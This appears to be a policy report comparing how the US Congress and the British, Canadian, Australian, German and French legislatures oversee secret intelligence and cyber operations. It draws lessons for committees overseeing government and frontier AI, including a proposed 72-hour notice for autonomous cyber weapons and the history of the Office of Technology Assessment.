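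Three sections of the current law set out the duty to inform the committees. The first, the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, makes the president responsible for keeping both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that the agencies are still planning. The president must also make sure that the committees are told promptly about any illegal activity and what the government is doing to correct it. Planned operations do not need the committees' approval.

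A second section, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, places a similar duty on the head of each agency. They must report significant failures as well as plans, and hand over documents that either committee requests, including the legal basis for an activity. But these duties apply only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. An agency could interpret that phrase broadly. The law partly limits this by barring agencies from withholding information from the committees on the ground that sharing it would be an unauthorised disclosure.

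In practice, each agency decides which of its activities are significant enough to report. It then normally has fourteen days to send a written notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The official examples of reportable activities include new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones, which might well cover some uses of AI. But if an agency does not recognise that a new technology is important, the committees may not hear about it.

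The strictest rules apply to covert action, meaning attempts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. The term excludes spying to gather information, as well as traditional military, diplomatic or police work. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to approve each covert action in a document called a finding.

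A finding must state that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. It must name every agency with a significant part in the action and disclose any plan to use outsiders, such as a foreign government. It cannot approve something that has already happened or permit a breach of the Constitution or any statute. If there is no time to write one, officials must record the president's decision at once and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.

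The president must then send the finding to both committees before the action begins and later report any significant change to the plan. Two exceptions for covert action and an informal custom for other activities weaken the basic rule.

| What the government is doing | Who in Congress hears about it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Significant intelligence activity other than covert action | All members of both intelligence committees | Normally within 14 days of the agency's decision to report it |
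| Especially sensitive activity of this kind, by custom | The leaders of the two committees from each party (the "Gang of Four") | No fixed time |
| Covert action | All members of both committees | Before it begins |
| Covert action in "extraordinary circumstances" | Eight congressional leaders (the "Gang of Eight") | Before it begins |
| Covert action without advance notice | All members of both committees | "In a timely fashion", with the president's reasons |

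### The Gang of Eight

The Gang of Eight consists of the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. A president can share a finding with only these eight people if "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States" make that essential.

The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces the exception to President Carter's failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Carter told the committees nothing until the mission was over. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress agreed, and expected presidents to use the exception rarely.

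The senators who sponsored the 1980 law also expected the eight to decide when the full committees should hear about an operation. They left the committees to write procedures for this, but neither seems to have done so. Members have said that the existing procedures came from the executive. In 2009 the House committee tried to take over the decision about when to limit a briefing. President Obama's advisers threatened a veto, and in 2010 Congress passed a milder Senate version.

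The 2010 law requires the president to give the eight a written explanation for leaving out everyone else. Within 180 days, the president must either let all committee members see the finding or write another explanation. The law does not limit how many times a president can extend the restriction this way. The other members do receive a general description of the finding, so they know that it exists.

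The eight cannot veto an operation. They can complain to the president, who would have to think carefully before ignoring all of them, and over time they can make funding harder to get. Covert actions usually begin with money from a CIA reserve fund that Congress refills each year. The eight could urge their colleagues not to refill it, but they would first have to decide to tell those colleagues about the operation.

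Supporters of the exception argue that it protects lives and vital operations while still involving Congress. Critics reply that the eight cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they hear with the rest of their committees. All eight are busy politicians, and only four specialise in intelligence.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chairman of the Senate committee, described this problem in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003. He had attended a White House briefing that day on a programme in which the National Security Agency intercepted some Americans' international communications without a warrant. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because security restrictions stopped him from consulting staff or counsel, he could neither fully evaluate the programme nor endorse it.

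Rockefeller kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure rooms and released it in December 2005, after *The New York Times* had revealed the programme. The letter proved that he had been worried, but it did not stop or change the surveillance. He could subpoena witnesses with his committee's support, and cleared experts worked nearby, but he could not turn to either without revealing what he had promised to keep secret. Letting each leader bring one cleared adviser would have addressed much of his complaint at little extra risk.

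The exception may not have applied. Before he became director of national intelligence in 2009, Dennis Blair told the Senate committee that neither the surveillance programme nor the CIA's detention of terrorism suspects was a covert action. On that view, officials should not have used Gang of Eight briefings for either. Secrecy News pointed out, however, that the public record on the detention programme was inconsistent.

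### The study of CIA detention

The detention programme also best shows what the committee's staff can do with full access and enough time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspects in secret prisons abroad and used methods such as waterboarding on some of them. It told the Senate committee's chairman and vice chairman about the methods in September 2002, after it had begun using them. The other members learned about them four years later, on the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the programme.

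In late 2007 the press reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Staff of the Senate committee then read the agency's written records of those sessions, which described treatment so harsh that in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study. The staff spent years reviewing more than six million pages of CIA documents in a building the agency provided in Virginia. The committee approved the study, which was more than 6,700 pages long, in December 2012 and published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014.

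The study concluded that the methods were not an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information about them to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. It counted 119 detainees, at least 26 of whom did not meet the CIA's own standards for detention. The staff reached these conclusions largely by comparing what the agency had told its overseers with its officers' internal messages from the time, a comparison they could not have made from briefings alone.

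The CIA admitted serious mistakes but denied that it had systematically misled anyone, and maintained that the detainees had provided valuable intelligence. Most of the committee's Republicans also rejected the study. They had withdrawn from the work in 2009, when the Justice Department widened a criminal investigation that made it difficult to interview CIA officers. They objected that the staff had written thousands of pages about these officers without interviewing any of them. The staff did have records of earlier interviews by the CIA and its inspector general, but the objection is reasonable, since documents don't always explain why people acted as they did.

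The working arrangements caused a separate dispute. The staff read the documents on a computer network the CIA had set up, with a section meant for the committee alone. They found an internal CIA review there that seemed to support some of their criticisms. The CIA suspected that the staff had obtained the review improperly and searched the committee's section of the network. It also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had broken the law.

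The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, revealed the search in a speech in March 2014 and suggested that it had violated the separation of powers. John Brennan, the CIA's director, at first dismissed the accusation. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. The Justice Department declined to pursue either side, and a review board that Brennan appointed later recommended no punishment. An AI committee that examined a company's records on the company's own computers could easily end up in a similar dispute.

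The study also depended on who controlled the committee. After Republicans won the Senate, the new chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch in January 2015 to return its copies of the full report, which is still classified. The staff established the facts in great detail, but only after the programme had ended.

### Publishing secrets over a president's objection

To publish the summary, the committee spent months negotiating with the White House and the CIA over what to black out. Resolution 400 gave it another option. The Senate can publish classified information even if the president objects, by the following steps:

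1. Any member of the committee can ask for a vote on releasing the information, and the committee must meet to vote within five days.
2. If the committee votes to release something that the executive wants to keep secret, it informs the Senate's majority and minority leaders, consults them, and then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object. The objection must be personal and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the danger outweighs any public interest in the information. If no objection arrives, the committee can publish.
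4. If the president does object, either the committee or the two party leaders acting together can refer the question to the full Senate.
5. The Senate takes up the question in a closed session, usually on the fourth day it sits after the committee's chairman has reported the matter, and must finish by the ninth. It then votes in public, without debate and without revealing the information. It can order publication, forbid it, or leave the final decision to the committee.

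Senators who ignore the procedure and disclose secrets themselves risk censure, removal from the committee or even expulsion.

The Senate is not known to have used these steps to publish anything over a president's objection. The House has a similar rule, and its committee voted under it in January 2018 to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Trump approved the release, so the vote didn't test what would happen if a president refused.

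The procedure is hard to use because a majority of the committee and then of the Senate must defy the president. Members may also fear that the agencies would tell them less afterwards. The procedure could still help the committee in negotiations, because the executive knows that it might lose a vote, but it is hard to tell how much influence this gives the committee in practice.

### Why members neglect the work

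In *Eyes on Spies*, the political scientist Amy Zegart found that Congress does considerably less oversight of intelligence than of other policy areas. She attributes this mostly to members' electoral incentives. Few voters ask about spy agencies, and a member who finds a problem often cannot tell voters about it.

Few outside groups could press members to act on intelligence or teach them about it. As the Congressional Research Service notes, members can acquire expertise only by working in the agencies or serving on the committees. Intelligence is also a poor fit for the "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described, which relies on outsiders to report problems. Hardly anyone outside the government can see enough to do so.

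Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* identifies two weaknesses that Congress has created for itself. One is limited expertise, to which term limits contributed. The other is weak power over budgets, since both chambers have repeatedly refused to let the intelligence committees appropriate money, according to Mother Jones. In an interview with Zegart before the 2022 elections, the political scientist Henry Farrell observed that members, especially in the House, seem not to value working on the intelligence committee.

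Zegart's account fits the rise and fall of congressional attention to intelligence. An observer quoted by the Congressional Research Service described long periods of "rather desultory police patrolling", interrupted by five shocks that temporarily energized legislators. These were the abuses of the 1970s, the Iran-Contra affair, the discovery that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was a Soviet spy, the attacks of 2001, and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

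Some people in the agencies have the opposite complaint. James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, said that the agencies need independent oversight because of their history of abuses, but that it can turn into micromanagement. Both complaints may be right, because a committee can send an agency hundreds of detailed questions and still miss an important programme.

Overseeing AI would probably bring members more attention than overseeing intelligence agencies does, because voters use AI products and many interest groups follow the subject. That attention might not extend to the work that most needs a committee, such as reading test results for a model the public has never heard of.

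### The 9/11 Commission's remedies

In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and warned that "tinkering with the existing structure is not sufficient". It proposed that Congress either merge the two committees into a joint one modelled on the atomic energy committee, or keep both and let each appropriate money as well as authorise it.

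Supporters of a joint committee hoped for less partisanship and a more complete view of the agencies. Opponents argued that two committees working separately can check each other's conclusions. They also thought a joint committee might have less influence in each chamber, which would tempt other committees to reclaim parts of intelligence oversight and so spread secrets more widely.

The case for the second remedy, giving one committee the power to both authorize and appropriate funds, was simpler. "The budget is where you have power," said Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice chair. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2018 that intelligence was only about 11 percent of the defence budget, so the defence appropriations subcommittees had little time for it. But combining the two powers would have removed a check within Congress, and the Appropriations Committees did not want to lose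 control of the money. Congress adopted neither remedy, though it accepted several smaller recommendations.

| Recommendation | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| A joint intelligence committee | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| Or authorisation and appropriation in the same committee | Not adopted. In 2004 the Senate voted for an appropriations subcommittee on intelligence but never set it up | Not adopted. An advisory panel linked the two committees from 2007 to 2011 |
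| No term limits | Adopted in 2004 | Eight-year limit kept |
| A majority of only one seat | In the charter since 1976, kept in 2004 | Not adopted |

The Senate's 2004 resolution also created a subcommittee on oversight and gave the intelligence committee more control over nominations. In 2007 the Senate's intelligence and appropriations committees agreed that their staff could attend each other's hearings. Christopher Bond, a former vice chairman of the intelligence committee, called the agreement weak. Senators Russell Feingold, John McCain and Richard Burr later proposed moving appropriations to the intelligence committee after all, but the Senate did not act on their resolution. Congress did begin requiring the government to publish the total budget of the national intelligence programme.

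An article from the Hoover Institution points out that Congress could have made nearly all the changes reformers wanted with new internal rules alone, so it could not blame the president for its failure to make them. By 2007 the Senate committee was worried enough about its own oversight to hold a hearing on it. In 2010 another national commission concluded that reform was still failing.

The reforms did improve the Senate committee, which gained experienced members and more staff of its own. Changing how a committee worked was easier than taking power from another committee. Anyone designing an AI committee should probably expect the same and, if they want budget power, ask for it at the start.

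### AI and the intelligence committees

The committees deal with AI mainly by overseeing what the intelligence agencies learn about other countries' AI and how the agencies use AI themselves. In 2025 Senator Todd Young introduced a bill that would require the director of national intelligence to write a strategy for sharing intelligence on critical and emerging technologies. The Senate referred it to the intelligence committee, according to wtfvote.us' *All referred bills*.

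The duty to inform applies only to government agencies, not to AI developers. If an agency buys a model, the committees can ask for the contract and the agency's tests, but the agency may not be able to obtain the developer's internal records. Under a nonbinding "sense of the Senate" provision in Resolution 400, agencies should supply records held by anyone they pay.

The intelligence committees can also miss military uses of AI. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examines who would be told about a cyberattack that an AI system carried out without human approval of each step. If the government ran the attack as a covert action, the intelligence committees would normally be notified in advance. If the armed forces ran it as a traditional military activity, the armed services and appropriations committees would be told instead, in a quarterly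 briefing on all such operations.

The delay is odd because the armed forces must report an operation to kill or capture a particular person within 48 hours. Malik and colleagues propose that the government report each use of an autonomous cyber weapon within 72 hours of authorising it. Congress could require this by amending the law on quarterly briefings. Of the oversight bodies they compared in six countries, only the American intelligence committees could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for non-military operations.

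## Parliamentary intelligence committees in Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany and France

The American intelligence committees normally learn of a covert action before it begins. Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany and France also let a few legislators read secret papers, but mostly on stricter terms. In Britain and Canada, the prime minister decides who can join the committee and can have passages removed from its reports. Several of these countries also have an ongoing-operations exclusion, a legal provision that keeps a committee from examining operations still under way. In some countries the committee can examine a spying mission once it ends, but a government AI system might run for years, so the same exclusion could indefinitely keep legislators from examining it.

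### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain's committee dates from 1994, and its current powers come from the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. Its nine members are drawn from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House appoints its own members. Parliament can reject a nominee but cannot appoint anyone the prime minister has not nominated. Ministers cannot serve, and the members elect their own chair. The Act does not require members to pass security vetting, but the Official Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to reveal what they learn.

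The committee oversees the three intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ) and several parts of government departments listed in its memorandum of understanding with the prime minister. When it asks an agency for information, the agency must either supply it or report that a secretary of state has decided to withhold it. Ministers have wide grounds for withholding information. If national security requires it, they can withhold details of sources, methods and particular operations, as well as anything a foreign government has supplied and does not want passed on. They can also withhold anything it would be proper to refuse an ordinary select committee.

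The Institute for Government points out that the committee relies on the government for its information. It can take evidence on oath but cannot summon a witness. This mattered most when it investigated British involvement in the mistreatment of detainees after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government would not let it question several of the intelligence officers it wanted to hear from, and in 2018 the committee ended the inquiry and published what it had. In February 2026 an MP asked for legislation that would let the committee summon witnesses and punish officials who misled it. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2013 Act was meant to ensure the committee had the access it needed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

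The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes how the committee clears its reports for publication. The agencies first check the facts, then request deletions, and must show what damage publishing each passage would do. If the committee rejects a request and the agency still expects serious damage, the agency's head must argue the case in person. The report then goes to the prime minister, who can insist on removing anything that would harm the agencies' work. The committee cannot overrule the prime minister, whereas the US Senate can, at least on paper, publish a secret over the president's objection. The committee marks deletions with asterisks in the published report and can send the prime minister a separate report on the secret parts.

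### Gaps after elections

Members of the British committee lose their places when Parliament dissolves, and the law sets no deadline for replacing them. The committee finished a report on Russia in 2019, but the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had not cleared it for publication when Parliament dissolved that November. A new committee was not in place until July 2020, and the report came out later that month. A prime minister can therefore easily delay an embarrassing report without formally refusing to publish it.

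Britain again had no committee from 30 May to 16 December 2024. Two days before the dissolution, the government invited the committee's views on changing its remit, but Parliament had already stopped sitting and the committee could not answer. The 2013 Act lets a new committee take over unfinished work, but new members still have to learn the subject. The committee began an inquiry into Iran in August 2021 and finished its report in November 2023, but the checks before publication were still going on in March 2025.

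The committee's slow pace would be a serious problem in overseeing AI. In May 2021, before ChatGPT existed, it opened an inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud technologies, and by March 2025 it had still not reported.

### The dispute over the British committee's staff

The Intelligence and Security Committee's staff have always been employees of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. This became much harder to defend in 2013, when the committee's remit expanded to include two Cabinet Office units. The committee and the government agreed that the staff should leave the department. They first planned to move them to Parliament, but that proved impossible, and the Cabinet Office promised safeguards until the staff could leave. The committee says that officials have ignored those promises in recent years and that the staff have come under "exceptional pressure".

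The Cabinet Office also controls the committee's budget. In 2013 ministers agreed to 15.1 full-time posts and £1.84 million a year. By 2024–25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine posts and £1.425 million, and at one point the committee had its fewest staff in over 20 years. Over the same period the National Security Secretariat, one of the two Cabinet Office units the committee oversees, grew from just over 100 people to more than 233. The committee said it needed subject experts to keep up with new technology but had too few posts to bring them in.

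In March 2024 the members of the Intelligence and Security Committee voted unanimously for an independent office linked to Parliament. An election interrupted the talks, and the new committee described an "oversight crisis" in May 2025. That July it met the prime minister, Keir Starmer, the first such meeting in more than ten years. According to the committee's *Press Notice Following the Committee's Meeting with the Prime Minister* (2025), he agreed to the extra resources and accepted that its independence "must be beyond question". In April 2026 Jarvis told Parliament that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the requested increase, but officials were still working with the committee to find the "best operating model".

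These complaints come mostly from the committee, which wanted more money, but the government conceded the main point about staffing in 2013 and still had not acted on it by 2026. A legislature founding an AI committee would do better to employ the staff itself from the start, because the executive has little reason to give up control later.

The committee's remit has also not kept up with changes in government. In 2018 the government began spreading national security work across more departments, but the memorandum still lists the same seven organisations as in 2013. A letter from two ministers added an eighth, the National Cyber Force, in 2020. The remit excludes the unit that vets foreign investment in British companies, including AI companies. A different committee, which cannot routinely handle classified information, scrutinises that unit. The memorandum also omits the science department,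 where the government set up its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

### Canada's committee of parliamentarians

Canada avoided this last problem by defining its committee's remit according to activity. Under the *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017), the committee can review any department's work that relates to national security or intelligence. Nobody has to update a list of covered bodies when the government moves a programme to another department or creates a new unit.

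In other ways the Canadian government has even more control than the British one. The Act states that the body is not a committee of Parliament, although all its members are legislators. It has up to eleven members, including at most three senators and at most five members of the House of Commons from the governing party. The prime minister consults the other parties' leaders and then recommends members to the cabinet, which appoints them and can also dismiss them. The prime minister also recommends the chair.

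Every member must obtain a security clearance and take an oath. A member who reveals a secret in a parliamentary debate cannot claim parliamentary privilege, as legislators normally can, and a prosecutor can use the speech as evidence. This probably makes departments more willing to share information, but a member who discovers serious wrongdoing has no lawful way to make it public without the government's agreement.

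The committee is entitled to any relevant information under a department's control, even confidential legal advice. The law makes exceptions for cabinet secrets, protected witnesses, the identities of confidential sources, and active police investigations that may lead to a prosecution. A minister can also withhold certain operational information if sharing it would harm national security. The minister must explain the refusal to the committee and send the decision and reasons to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, a separate watchdog, so both bodies would have a record of repeated refusals.

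The prime minister can order changes to the committee's reports before publication. The committee has its own secretariat, staffed by public servants who do not work for any department it reviews. Since 2022 the law has required the government to appoint a new committee within 60 days of Parliament's first sitting after an election. Under the same rule, Britain would have had a committee again by early September 2024 instead of mid-December.

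### Australia, Germany and France

The other three committees are closer to ordinary parliamentary bodies. Parliament's own employees support them, and their members do not need security clearances.

| Country | Who chooses the members | Are members vetted? | Who can withhold information | Who controls what the reports reveal | Who employs the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The prime minister nominates, and each House appoints | No | A secretary of state | The prime minister, after consulting the committee | The Cabinet Office |
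| Canada | The cabinet, on the prime minister's recommendation | Yes | The responsible minister, with reasons | The prime minister | The committee's own secretariat |
| Australia | Each chamber appoints, on nominations from the government's leaders | No | Ministers, for operational secrets | The committee, after taking ministers' advice on secrets | Parliament |
| Germany | The Bundestag elects them | No | The federal government, with reasons | The panel, within the secrecy laws | The Bundestag |
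| France | Some committee chairs sit by right, and the presidents of the two chambers choose the rest | No | The government | The delegation, within the secrecy laws | Parliament |

Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security cannot review particular operations, but a recent law lets it ask the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security to investigate an agency's operational activities. The law also requires the inspector-general to brief the committee every year, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Parliament passes national intelligence oversight bill*. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 15, 2025-26* (2025) describes the inspector-general as an independent office that oversees the intelligence agencies. This arrangement lets legislators have an operation examined without seeing the details themselves. An AI committee could use a similar arrangement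 with a government testing institute, provided the institute was independent enough to criticise the agencies it worked with.

Germany has done more than Britain to keep oversight going between meetings and between elections. A 2016 law gave its Parliamentary Oversight Panel a permanent commissioner, whom the president of the Bundestag appoints for five years at the panel's request. The commissioner investigates on the panel's behalf, attends its meetings and has staff in the Bundestag's administration. This gives busy legislators someone who can work on oversight full time and is independent of the government. After an election, the old panel stays in office until the new Bundestag has elected another, so oversight does not lapse as it has in Britain.

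France's Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence has the least access to operational information. It publishes an annual report and can question ministers and the heads of the intelligence services, but by law it cannot receive information about current operations or the government's instructions about them.

### Operations still under way

These exclusions would keep most committees from receiving the 72-hour notice that Malik and colleagues propose for autonomous cyber weapons. They scored six bodies on five dimensions: four of the committees above, the American intelligence committees and India's defence committee. They did not score Canada's committee, though they use its law as a model.

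| Body | Legal access to secrets | Can compel evidence | Closed sessions | Public findings | Covers government cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the prime minister's review | Yes, but not ongoing operations |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited | Partly |
| India | No | No | No | No | No |
| Germany | The government must inform the panel but can refuse | No | Yes | Limited | No |
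| France | Yes | Limited | Yes | Limited | Not ongoing operations or instructions about them |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not particular operations |

Five of the six have some legal access to secrets and can hear them in private. But a 72-hour notice would describe a particular operation that is about to start or already running, and several of the laws exclude such operations. At most one of the six, the American committees, could receive such a notice, and only for covert actions. The researchers think the exclusions were part of the original bargain, in which governments agreed to share secrets and legislators agreed not to second-guess operations in progress.

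The legal barriers differ a good deal:

- Australia's law excludes particular operations altogether, including finished ones, so waiting does not help.
- Britain's committee can look into an operation if it and the prime minister both agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest.
- France's exclusion covers the government's instructions as well as the operation, so it would probably cover the authorisation that the notice is supposed to report.
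- Germany's panel oversees three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and the government can refuse to discuss matters at the core of its own responsibility.
- Canada's committee can review an ongoing operation unless the responsible minister decides that this would harm national security.

India's committee has no legal right to classified briefings, so it would need that right before an exclusion could even matter.

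The conclusion is too strong for Britain. The 2013 Act also lets the committee consider an operation if the prime minister asks it to, or if an agency or department volunteers the information. So a British government could send the committee a 72-hour notice without a new law. But the committee could not insist on one, and a government with something to hide is unlikely to send it.

Canada's version of the exclusion is the most useful to copy. A minister who blocks a review must give the committee reasons. Once the review would no longer be harmful or the activity has ended, the minister must tell the committee that the review can go ahead. The committee therefore knows that something is happening, and the operation does not stay off limits forever. However, the Canadian law includes no duty to tell the committee about the operation in the first place.

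### A notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues would create this duty for autonomous offensive systems that might affect civilian infrastructure. They would exempt purely defensive systems so that the rule does not discourage governments from using AI to protect their own networks.

The notice would confirm that officials had identified the unit and commander responsible and had assessed whether the attack was proportionate. It would also describe the targets and the foreseeable side effects, but leave out the underlying secret evidence. The minister could postpone the committee's full review during the operation, but would have to give reasons and allow the review once the operation ended. The committee could later publish a censored summary.

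Agencies might send bland notices with little in them, so under the proposal the committee could question, in private, the technical staff who carried out the internal review. Writing a misleading page is easier than keeping up a false account when somebody asks who read the file and what they considered. The idea comes from the British committee's practice, which is a slightly awkward model given how the detainee inquiry ended. The questioning would work only if the committee had a legal right to call those staff, which the British Act does not provide.

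They acknowledge that there is little evidence legislators would use such a power. Questioning officials in this way is "police patrol" oversight, which McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to avoid. A dated notice is meant to act as an alarm and give members a limited task with an obvious starting point. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

They also found a loophole in their own first draft. If the duty applied only once officials found that they had established who was responsible, the government could avoid it by never making that finding. They therefore tie the duty to the authorisation, which must come before anyone can use the weapon.

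The study's account of American law is probably incomplete. It mentions only the quarterly briefings on military cyber operations, but another section of the US Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive military cyber operations. That notice comes after the operation, not when it is authorised, so the proposal would still fill a gap, but a smaller one than the study suggests.

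The scores deserve some caution too. The researchers scored the laws themselves, without a second team to check them. They then had a large language model score the same laws in three separate sessions, without seeing the paper. The sessions agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), but kappa was only 0.24 on whether a body can compel evidence. The model's scores matched the researchers' exactly in only 53 percent of cases, though 94 percent were within one step. Where they differed, the researchers had usually been more generous.

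All three sessions also found that only the American committees could receive the notice, although they rated Germany as a partial case. Their agreement is useful but fairly weak support, because sessions of one model can easily share a mistake. The compulsion scores look especially doubtful, because the study gives Britain a "yes" although ministers can refuse its committee, and Germany a "no" although its panel has a legal right to demand files and question intelligence officers.

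The study also reports that no legislature reviewed any of three past cyber operations in advance. It attributes two to Russia and China, where nobody would expect an independent legislature to check the security services. Only Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme, is relevant to how democracies behave. The evidence that Congress did not hear about it beforehand comes from a journalist's book.

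### AI systems in training and in government use

The 72-hour proposal concerns weapons that states use, and its reasoning applies only partly to the companies that build frontier AI. A company training a model for its own purposes is not conducting a government operation, so an ongoing-operations exclusion would not normally apply. But the committees' rights to information would not extend to the company. Canada's committee can request information that a department controls. If a government institute had tested the model, the committee could request the results, provided they related to national security, but it could not request the developer's own records. A legislature that wanted those records would have to pass a law requiring the developer to provide them.

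Under such a duty, a developer could report a large training run within 72 hours without much trouble, because the run has a fairly clear beginning. But nobody knows at that point exactly what the model will be able to do. The notice could give the planned size of the run and the safety tests to follow. A later notice, sent after the tests were finished and before the company's own staff began relying on the model, would be more useful.

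Government use of AI is closer to what the intelligence committees already do, but copying their exclusion for ongoing operations could do real damage. If an intelligence agency used a model every day to choose which intercepted messages its analysts read, the operation would have no natural end. Even under Canada's fairly generous law, a minister could block a review for as long as the system was in use and the minister considered the review harmful. An AI committee's charter could make each refusal expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless the minister gave new reasons. But a minister could keep renewing the refusal, as American presidents can with restricted briefings on covert action, so the charter should also set a final limit.

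Separating the AI system from the operations in which an agency uses it would also help. A committee does not need to know which network an autonomous cyber weapon is attacking to ask how the agency tested it, how often it picked the wrong target in trials, and who can switch it off. The British and Australian exclusions cover "particular" operations, which appears to leave room for such questions. Agencies might still argue that test results reveal their methods, and in Britain a minister could withhold the results on that ground. A new charter should therefore state that the committee can see test results even while the system is in use.

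Model updates complicate a duty to notify the committee when a system is authorised. An agency might approve a system once and then replace the model inside it several times a year. Notices for every small change would overwhelm the committee, but a single notice at the start would soon be out of date. American law already requires presidents to report significant changes to a covert action, and an AI law could similarly require notice when a new version gained abilities or needed less human approval. If the agency alone judged which changes were significant, the committee would need technical staff who could challenge its judgement.

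Oversight is also harder in countries that buy their AI abroad. British ministers can withhold information from the committee if a foreign government supplied it and does not want it shared. If American officials gave Britain their assessment of an American model on those terms, a minister could keep it from the committee even if British agencies used the model every day. The government could reduce this risk by negotiating the committee's access before accepting the assessment, because it would have much less bargaining power afterwards.

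## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The intelligence committees rely on their own small staffs to understand what agencies show them. With the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress tried to build a larger group of experts that all its committees could share. The office's scientists and engineers wrote technology assessments, which analyzed for legislators what a technology could do, its effects, and the policy options. The office could tell legislators whether a technical claim was credible, but it could not pass laws or cut an agency's budget itself. Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Some members have been trying to bring it back ever since, most recently in October 2026, when they gave AI as one of their main reasons.

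### How Congress designed the office

In the 1960s, members of Congress worried that almost all their technical advice came from the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees often had to rely on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts.

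The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 put the office under a board of six senators and six representatives, with each chamber's seats split equally between the parties regardless of election results. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which required at least one vote from each party. It appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early. The director sat with the board but could not vote.

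The office had an advisory council made up of ten outside experts and the heads of the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The council's purpose was never very clear. Emilio Daddario, who had introduced the first bill for the office and became its first director, said in 1977 that Congress had invented the council in "a hurried effort" to get some public input.

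Committee chairs could request a full study, either for themselves or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also order one, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Ordinary members could not request one themselves. This kept the workload under control, but it also meant most of Congress had little direct contact with the office's main product.

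Executive agencies had to give the office any information it requested. The office could publish its findings unless national security law prevented this or the board withheld material exempt from disclosure under freedom of information law. The Act barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities. An office with the same charter could not test an AI model in its own facility, but it could pay a contractor to test one.

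Congress gave the office $2 million for 1974 and $21.3 million for 1995, its largest budget before adjusting for inflation. From 1985 the law limited the permanent staff to 143, but temporary employees and contractors brought the total to about 200 in the early 1990s. The office produced about 750 publications in all, including full assessments, background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings.

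### From request to publication

*Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives the most detailed account of how the office worked. It lists fifteen stages in a full assessment, beginning with conversations with committee staff. An assessment took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost an average of $500,000.

The office's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) shows what those stages involved. In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was widely called Star Wars because many of the proposed weapons would operate in space. The House Armed Services Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the office to assess the idea.

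Requests like this seldom surprised the office, because its staff suggested topics to committees. A Senate aide told Warner that the staff were constantly "lobbying" legislators to ask for studies. An internal panel then considered who would use the report and what the work would require, and the board decided whether to go ahead. The board approved the missile defence study on 22 March 1984. It met about four times a year, usually for less than an hour, and rarely questioned a proposal at length because members' aides had already settled any disagreements.

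Thomas Karas led the project, with a small team of analysts and three contractors. Its 21-member advisory panel included physicists, retired generals, executives from defence companies and Robert McNamara, a former Secretary of Defense. Such panels typically met three times to criticise the work, but members did not have to endorse the result. In December 1984 the team held a workshop on Soviet military thinking with six outside specialists.

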